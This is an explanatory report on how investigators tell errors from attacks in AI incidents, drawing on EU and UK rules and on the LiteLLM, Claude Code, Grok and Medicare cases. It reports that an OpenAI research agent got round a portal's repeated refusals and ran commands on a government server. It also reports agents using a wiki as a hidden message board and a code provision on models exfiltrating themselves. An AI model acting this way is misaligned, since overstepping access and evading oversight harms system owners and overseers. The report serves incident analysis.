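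From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans deployers from using AI to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. This ban on use depends on the user's intent, and the recitals explicitly exclude accidental generation. A provider can break the rules without intending such output if the output was foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards were inadequate. Those safeguards have to account for foreseeable attempts to get round them.

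### General-purpose models

Article 55 applies to companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having *systemic risk*. The hospital's email assistant might run on such a model, but the duties belong to the model's provider. *Article 55* (activeMind.legal) requires the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use, to protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and to report serious incidents.

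The European Commission's *Recital 115* lists accidental leakage of a model alongside unauthorised releases, the circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks and theft, although the article doesn't distinguish accidents from attacks. The recital treats leakage as a security problem because a leak can make malicious use possible.

The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply. Its demands fall unevenly on the three sources of harm:

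- *Outside attackers.* The provider sets a "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers it intends to withstand, much as RAND's levels do. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the measures that follow include reducing exploitable vulnerabilities, blocking unauthorised network access and protecting unreleased weights.
- *Insiders.* ALLAI lists insider threats among the dangers that the provider must protect against. The code extends this to models that try to copy themselves out or sabotage the provider's work, so it adopts the view of an AI agent as a possible insider.
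- *Accidents.* No separate security measure deals with honest mistakes, though many of the measures against theft would also limit a leak. The broader risk assessment does cover harm without an attacker. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the Commission's example of losing control over a model.

Some of the code's organisational rules could also prevent errors. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market. The code also suggests clearly assigning responsibility for overseeing systemic risk and involving senior managers where appropriate. Clearer responsibilities might have helped at OpenAI, where on-call staff let the June test run continue.

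Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out that the Omnibus left these duties in force. Stieffatre reported in *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* that the Commission could impose penalties only from 2 August 2026. A provider may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but the Omnibus notes that codes of practice don't create the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised European standard creates.

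### ETSI EN 304 223 and the UK code

ETSI EN 304 223 is a European standard for securing AI systems. It grew out of a voluntary code that the UK government published in January 2025, and has the same thirteen principles in five phases. The principles are paraphrased here, with an assessment of how far each phase deals with error:

| Phase | Principles | Bearing on error |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Make staff aware of threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Keep people responsible | Principle 4 directly; 2 also covers unexpected inputs and system failures |
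| Development | 5. Track and protect assets; 6. Secure infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test | 8 and 9 help to find mistakes; 5 can reveal a wrong file |
| Deployment | 10. Inform users and others affected | Directly, by explaining how to use the system and where it fails |
| Maintenance | 11. Supply updates and patches; 12. Monitor behaviour | 12 covers drift as well as poisoning |
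| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Limits forgotten copies as well as theft |

No principle deals with error alone, but principles 4 and 10 come closest. Under principle 10, for example, the X-ray company could explain to radiologists what the score means.

Research commissioned by the UK government had already emphasized attackers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024) assessed how malicious actors could exploit weaknesses in four phases, from design to maintenance. The research team, from Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University, found 22 publications that discussed risks in data collection and preparation but only seven on distribution and maintenance. The UK code and ETSI's standard add a separate phase for the end of a system's life.

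Batzolis and colleagues note that the ETSI standard covers confidentiality, integrity and availability, but they class it as high-level guidance that doesn't analyse each lifecycle stage separately. Those three properties don't account for a model that misreads a scan without any breach of security, and neither does NIST's 2012 guide.

### A lifecycle with 32 stages

Batzolis and colleagues proposed a more detailed lifecycle for language-model systems, with six stages for data, nine for the model, five for distribution and twelve for the application. They drew a boundary wherever a different attacker could get in, different material was exposed or the kind of access changed. For example, they separated fine-tuning on sample answers from training on people's preferences because the people who prepare the sample answers could poison the fine-tuning, while the people who rate answers could poison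 the preference training.

They then assigned provisions from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, to the layers where they apply. They classed each provision by whether it shapes decisions, such as which data to collect, or requires evidence, such as logs and reports. By their count, 10 of the 11 provisions for the data and model layers shape decisions, while all 22 assigned to later points require evidence. They conclude that a company could satisfy every later requirement after making bad early choices that nobody outside the company had checked.

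The study also identifies three handovers of responsibility:

| Handover | What should pass | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| From the data team to the model team | Provenance records, bias assessments, consent documents, summaries of training data | Nobody outside checks that the records are complete before training starts |
| From the model team to distribution | Declaration of conformity, technical documentation, model description | A gap in the documents carries over into everything regulators and customers receive |
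| From provider to deployer | Day-to-day responsibility for human oversight, logging and telling users about the AI; the provider keeps monitoring the system after sale | The deployer can't see the early choices on which its own duties depend |

The study is about security, but the handovers are also useful for finding errors. At the first handover, the data team might forget to mention that one clinic's scans came from a machine with the wrong contrast setting. Under the AI Act, the company, as provider, is responsible for both teams, so it can't excuse the fault by showing which team forgot.

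The 10-to-1 split is less secure than it looks. Batzolis and colleagues call their mapping interpretive and accept that other analysts might move some provisions to neighbouring stages, though they expect the overall pattern to remain. But their definitions make that pattern likely before any provision is mapped. Their examples of shaping decisions are choices about data, training and a model's limits, which are made in early stages, while their examples of evidence include logging and incident reports, which mostly come later.

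The counts are also inconsistent. The published table gives 10 early and 22 later provisions if each range of articles or functions counts once, and 11 and 24 if each item in a range counts separately. Neither method gives the stated 11 and 22. The paper also describes the Act's rules for general-purpose models (Articles 53 to 55) as evidence-producing. Two of those rules are among the 11 early provisions, so at most nine would shape decisions.

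Some of the legal assignments are doubtful too. The study places human oversight (Article 14) and logging (Article 12) in the application layer and makes the deployer responsible for them. But both articles set design requirements for the provider, and the deployer's duties to supervise the system and keep its logs are in Article 26. For example, a rule that a radiologist must be able to override the ranking affects design decisions long before the hospital installs the system. The table also omits Article 15, which would be hard to put in only one class because it affects design and requires a declaration of accuracy.

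The fines that the study associates with later stages, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, can also apply to a provider that breaks the rules on training data or risk management. The study therefore goes too far in claiming that enforcement is absent from the data and model layers. It is more convincing in its narrower point that a regulator usually learns about early choices from documents the provider wrote, often after training has made those choices expensive to change.

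The model's stage boundaries don't depend on ordinary error or other harm without an attacker. The model treats all four of its classes of actor (outside adversaries, insiders, supply-chain intermediaries and end users) as sources of attack. Some stages do include harm without an attacker, such as the decline in quality when developers repeatedly train models on other models' output.

A lifecycle designed to find mistakes would probably have different stages. It would need a planning stage, since none of the 32 stages comes before data sourcing. It might combine the two kinds of fine-tuning if the same tired people prepared both datasets, and separate day and night shifts if more mistakes happened at night. The hospital can still use the 32 stages to look for attacks, but it should add a planning stage and ask at each handover what an honest colleague might have left out.

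## Finding out whether an incident was an error or an attack

An incident usually starts with a symptom that either an error or an attack could have caused, even if a risk register lists the two separately. When the hospital's X-ray system starts to rank scans from the emergency ward too low, the radiologists have to protect patients before anyone knows the cause.

### Containing the harm and keeping the evidence

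The hospital should first stop using the rankings and read the scans in order of arrival, which works whatever went wrong. It can then pause retraining, freeze changes to the labels and the model, and suspend every account that might be involved. It should suspend the accounts at about the same time, because an intruder who loses one may use another to delete the logs. These steps are easy to reverse if the cause turns out to be a wrong setting.

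Containment can destroy evidence. If a technician reinstalls the server from scratch, the hospital gets a clean system but loses the file that would have explained the fault. When OpenAI rebuilt its package service before the Hugging Face breach, it also cleared the agents' message board.

The second step is therefore to copy the evidence before repairing anything. The hospital needs the model file that was running, its settings, the recent training data and logs going back to well before Monday. It should suspend automatic deletion of old logs and store the copies where nobody under investigation can change them. If a supplier hosts the model, the hospital has to ask the supplier to keep the exact version, since an update could replace it within days.

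An AI agent leaves further evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) names three kinds of information investigators need: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. The paper traces incidents to the agent's training and design, to its inputs and surroundings, and to flaws in how it observes, understands, decides or acts. It links each possible cause to the information investigators could use to test it.

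### Reconstructing the change

Next, the investigators convert every log to the same time zone and build a timeline. They find that somebody used a technician's account to change the contrast setting on the ward's scanner at 2.10 on Sunday morning. When they restore the old setting on a test copy, the rankings return to normal. They now know that the change caused the symptom, but not whether it was an error or an attack, because the test would give the same result either way.

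Most technical evidence is like this. It establishes an event and leaves the purpose open:

| Evidence | What it shows about the event | What it adds about intent |
|---|---|---|
| A file no longer matches its hash | The file changed | Nothing |
| A log entry under the technician's account | Somebody used the account | Little, since she or a thief could have done so |
| The change bypassed review | A control failed, or somebody avoided it | Some, though people also skip reviews to save time |
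| The change affects only a few chosen patients | The harm is selective | More, unless those patients share a clinic or machine |
| Somebody deleted the log entry or forged an approval | Somebody altered the record | A good deal |
| Somebody registered a lookalike web address beforehand | Somebody prepared | A great deal |

The table omits the size of the harm because it is a poor guide to intent. A faulty script can damage more records than a careful saboteur would choose to.

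### Testing rival explanations

The hospital has at least four explanations to test. The technician may have chosen the wrong setting by mistake, she may have chosen it to cause harm, a supplier's update may have reset the scanner through her account, or a thief may have used her password. If an update reset the scanner, other hospitals with the same scanner should have the same problem. If someone stole her password, there might be a login from an unfamiliar address while she was somewhere else. It is harder to tell a mistake from sabotage because the same person would have acted at the same machine in both cases.

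Investigators can use simple arithmetic to check their first impressions. Suppose, before looking at the details, they think an unexplained change is 20 times as likely to be an error as an attack. They then find that somebody deleted the log entry. If that happens after half of attacks but only one error in 100, the deletion is 50 times as likely under an attack. The odds become 50 to 20 in favour of an attack, a probability of about 71%. Learning that the change was made on a Sunday night would hardly move the odds if the technician normally works then.

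The investigators can multiply in this way only when the pieces of evidence are independent. A login from abroad and a login at an odd hour may share the same innocent explanation, such as a holiday.

### The cost of each wrong answer

If the hospital mistakes an attack for an error, it corrects the setting, but the attacker still has the password and now knows how long the hospital takes to notice. If it mistakes an error for an attack, security staff may spend a week looking for an intruder while the confusing menu that caused the mistake goes unfixed. The technician also learns not to report the next mistake, which undermines blame-free reporting.

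These costs are seldom equal. If closing an attack as an error would cost the hospital $500,000 on average, and treating an error as an attack would cost $40,000, the security response is worth starting whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 40,000 ÷ 540,000, or about 7%. That threshold makes sense for changing passwords and checking for other intrusions, but it is far too low for dismissing someone, so the hospital should decide on the security response and any dismissal separately.

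For the same reason, the final report should give a separate confidence level for each finding. The hospital might have high confidence that the setting caused the low rankings and that the change came from the technician's account, but only moderate confidence that she made a mistake. The report should also state what evidence would change these findings. Investigators should be allowed to conclude "cause unknown", because if they have to choose between "error" and "attack", they will tend to pick whichever is more convenient.

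### LiteLLM: an attack that first looked like a crash

LiteLLM is open-source software that lets programs use many companies' AI models through one interface. On 24 March 2026 somebody uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, Python's public package index. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code looked for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to an address that resembled the developers' own.

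The first sign of the attack could easily have been mistaken for a bug. Integrity360, a security company, reports that researchers at FutureSearch discovered the attack because the malware kept starting copies of itself until their system crashed. This was a programming mistake by the attackers, and the theft might have gone on longer without it.

The attackers' actions before and after the crash are much better evidence of intent. They had registered the lookalike address in advance. Once the attack was public, they flooded the discussion with spam and used maintainers' accounts to close it as "not planned". Someone who uploaded the wrong file by accident would have no reason to do any of these things.

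The developers were less sure how the attackers got in. They believed the attackers came through Trivy, a security scanner in their build system that had been compromised earlier, and used stolen credentials to upload the packages outside the normal release process. Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, made the same connection on the day of the attack. LiteLLM's notice sensibly uses words such as "believe" and "may be linked" for the route, because the attack is certain but its starting point is not.

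Because the LiteLLM team treated the upload as malicious, it replaced its credentials as well as deleting the two bad versions. Deletion alone would have been enough if the upload had been a mistake, but it would have left the attackers with working credentials. The team also paused new releases and hired Google's Mandiant to examine the publishing process. It then compared the last 20 versions with the public source code to see whether the attackers had tampered with earlier versions, and LiteLLM says that an outside firm, Veria Labs, reviewed the result. This comparison would miss malicious code that was also in the public source, so the team checked the source too.

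The timeline is still unclear. LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes from 10.39 UTC, or until about 11.19, but Integrity360 says the researchers made their discovery at 11.48. PyPI may have acted on an earlier warning, or one of the times may be wrong. As a precaution, LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the software before 16.00 without fixing the version number to check their systems. However, the scanning scripts on the same page check only up to 12.44 by default.

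### Claude Code: a mistake in a release

A week later, Anthropic published internal source code for Claude Code, its programming agent. Version 2.1.88 included a source map, a file that links compressed code to the code its developers wrote. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the map gave access to nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) says a security researcher, Chaofan Shou, found the file on 31 March and posted about it. Within hours, people had copied the code to several public sites.

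Anthropic called the incident "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", which is probably right. Someone stealing the code could have copied it quietly, whereas a file in an official release was certain to attract attention and easy to trace to a particular build. But an employee trying to embarrass the company might have wanted that attention, and the release alone isn't enough to rule that out. The build settings, the record of who changed them and a comparison with the previous version would be better evidence than the company's statement.

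The statement also combines a claim about cause with one about consequences. Nobody had to break in, but outsiders got code that Anthropic had meant to keep private and could study it for weaknesses as they could have a stolen copy. The company said the release exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials, so it had less to replace than LiteLLM did.

Fortune (2026) noted that the release came days after Anthropic accidentally exposed other internal files. Two lapses so close together might make an investigator suspect an insider. They could also share a cause in how the company publishes material, or be unrelated, since one involved a content management system and the other a software package. If Anthropic's investigators had concluded only "human error" both times, they couldn't have told these possibilities apart.

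### Grok: a deliberate change for an undisclosed purpose

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions on X. xAI said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and broke the company's policies.

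The act itself was almost certainly deliberate. A typing slip wouldn't produce a political instruction, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that its review process for such changes "was circumvented". But someone who avoids a review doesn't necessarily want to do harm. The person may have wanted to damage xAI, which would be sabotage, or to spread a political message, please a manager or correct what they saw as bias without waiting for approval. That last motive would make the act closer to a radiologist sharing her password, though with much worse judgement.

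xAI promised checks to stop its employees from changing the prompt without review, which suggests that an employee was responsible. The public statement doesn't exclude an intruder using an employee's account. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* asked who had made the change, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out that xAI hadn't said what happened to the staff involved. Without the account logs, the text of the change and the person's explanation, outsiders can have high confidence in a deliberate change and very little in its purpose.

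"Rogue tampering" is therefore a stronger description than the published evidence supports. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised modification for a similar incident in February. The repetition is good evidence that xAI had weak control over its prompts, but it doesn't establish that the same person made both changes, so it is poor evidence about motive. The Decoder adds that xAI hadn't clarified whether the May change also explained a reply in which Grok questioned the Holocaust's death toll, so the extent of the incident was uncertain too.

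An outside investigator would face two smaller problems. Platformer reports that somebody deleted many of Grok's replies within hours, which limited their spread but also removed public evidence, and only xAI would know whether it kept copies. xAI also gave the time of the change in "PST" (Pacific Standard Time), but California uses daylight time in May, so the change could have been an hour earlier than a literal reading implies. That hour could matter when matching the change to a login.

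xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the incident. Outsiders can now notice a strange instruction sooner, whether somebody added it maliciously or carelessly, but they still can't see who wrote it or why.

### The OpenAI agent on the Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an agent a research question about public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The agent ended up running commands on a server belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that its models used Australian government websites in unauthorised ways.

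Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, which allows an unusually detailed timeline:

| Date in eastern Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. (18 June in the US) | After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent breaks into the Medicare statistics portal |
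| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident during a review of past runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness in the portal |

The email reported a "security vulnerability", which was accurate but made the incident sound like a weakness someone had spotted instead of one an agent had already exploited. The report took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. A clearer label and a phone call would probably have helped more than another week of analysis.

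OpenAI told reporters that it had spent the time since August "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it is better to warn people with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have become known without the email.

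Both OpenAI's and the Australian government's first accounts of the incident later changed. On 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. In a later statement, relayed by IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI did not report access to individual patients' records in either statement. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister said the activity on three other websites appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. In its later statement, OpenAI said that agents used an exposed access key on a Victorian health reporting system and received internal logs and settings from a crime statistics service in New South Wales.

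An early notice can be useful despite such errors if it separates what the company has confirmed from what it is still checking. A company that writes "We have found no evidence" should also say where it looked.

Whether the breach was an accident depends on whether the word describes the conduct of OpenAI's staff or of the agent. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon called it accidental. On the evidence so far, that is fair to the staff, who had set a question that the model was supposed to answer from published statistics, although they ran it without the full safeguards of the company's public products. The word fits the agent's conduct less well. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent found a way round after the portal had repeatedly refused it access. The agent made the server run commands,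 which an honest user who had reached the wrong page by mistake wouldn't usually do after being refused.

Services Australia couldn't have told from its own logs whether the incident was an error or an attack, because the agent's commands would probably look much like a human intruder's. The evidence that nobody had ordered a break-in is in OpenAI's records of the task, the instructions and the agent's actions. An independent investigator would want those records and, ideally, a chance to repeat the run. The agent's written reasoning could also show whether it understood that it was breaking in, but this evidence may become less useful. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found that the reasoning of its newer model, Astra, can reveal substantially less about misbehaviour.

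Investigating after the fact is also expensive. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day on a review of about 50 petabytes of data going back to November 2025.

### How common each cause is

The investigators at the hospital started with odds of 20 to 1 for an error, and it would be convenient to take such odds from a public source. Three well-known ones are the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects risks from published documents; the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm; and Verizon's annual report on data breaches. They count different things:

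| Source | Unit | What it records about cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository, first edition (2024) | 777 risks from 43 documents | Intent, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment | 35% intentional, 37% unintentional; 10% before deployment, 65% after |
| AI Incident Database | Publicly reported incidents, with numbers above 1,700 by 2026 | A description of each incident | No established split between error and attack |
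| Verizon's 2024 report | 10,626 confirmed data breaches | Actions such as error, hacking and deception | Errors in 28% of breaches |

MIT's nearly equal shares reflect how often the documents describe intentional and unintentional risks, not how often each causes harm. If twenty documents warn of the same attack, it can count twenty times without ever having happened. The timing figures are also a poor guide to the stage at which a cause enters, because a wrong label from the second stage may first cause harm in the sixth.

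The AI Incident Database records real events, but only those that someone has reported publicly. Its entries on the Australian government include an error (a consultancy's report that cited works that don't exist), a case of misuse (a phishing campaign), and the Medicare breach, which involved an agent with no known human attacker. An investigator couldn't infer the likely cause of a fourth incident from a count that grouped all three as "AI incidents".

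Verizon's figure is the most clearly connected to error, but it covers breaches of all kinds of computer system and leaves out AI failures that expose no data. Verizon attributed a rise in the share of errors that year partly to new contributors from bodies that receive mandatory breach notifications. The figure can therefore change when the contributors change, even if staff make no more mistakes. Verizon's better-known "human element" figure, 68% that year, isn't an error rate either, because it includes breaches in which criminals tricked people.

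Adding the three together would be meaningless. The LiteLLM attack could be one risk in MIT's collection, one incident in a database and, if every affected organisation lost information, thousands of breaches in Verizon's data. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports more than 2,500 affected organisations. The OECD's monitor also has an earlier entry for the same attack, *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026), so even a count from a single source can include one event twice. The hospital's faulty import script might not appear in any of the three.

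The hospital would do better to base the starting odds on its own records of unexplained changes and, if they will share them, those of similar hospitals. Its likelihood ratings for errors and attacks can't supply the odds directly, because the attack scale has no frequencies. Since there are so few confirmed attacks, the investigators should also try odds of 5 to 1 and 100 to 1 in favor of an error. Once they take the deleted log entry into account, these odds give probabilities of an attack of about 91% and 33%. All the resulting probabilities are well above the 7% at which the security response is worthwhile, so the hospital can act without knowing which starting odds are right.

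### Reporting rules

Incident-reporting laws differ in whether they require organisations to report suspected intent. The EU's data protection law covers both accidental and unlawful breaches of personal data, and generally gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the regulator. Under the EU's NIS2 directive on network security, which applies to many hospitals, an organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Where applicable, it must state in the warning whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act. A fuller notification is due at 72 hours, and a final report giving the likely type of threat or root cause is normally due a month after that. This order suits an investigation well because the organisation can report a suspicion before it has to explain the incident.

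The duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems under Article 73 of the AI Act depends on harm and causation, not intent. The provider must report once it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and usually within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. It can send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. For medical devices such as the X-ray system, the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights, since device law has its own reporting rules.

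California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, generally gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The definition covers incidents with different causes, including unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model with the same result, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A developer has to explain why the incident qualifies and say whether it involved internal use of a model, but doesn't have to classify it as an error or an attack. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. The Medicare breach would probably not have met California's definition, because it injured nobody and the agent isn't known to have deceived OpenAI.

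How a company classifies an incident can determine whether anyone outside hears of it. OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI saw this as another example of misalignment it had already documented, and didn't disclose it at the time. OpenAI handled another case through its normal process for security incidents and disclosed it the next day. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU's code of practice sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki case doesn't fit cleanly into either category.

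OpenAI has promised a framework for reporting misalignment, and says it would welcome the mandatory reporting that Australia is considering. Either would work better if an observable event, such as an agent entering a system without permission, triggered the duty to report. If the duty began only after the company had decided what the agent intended, OpenAI would have had a reason to keep investigating in August instead of telling Services Australia.
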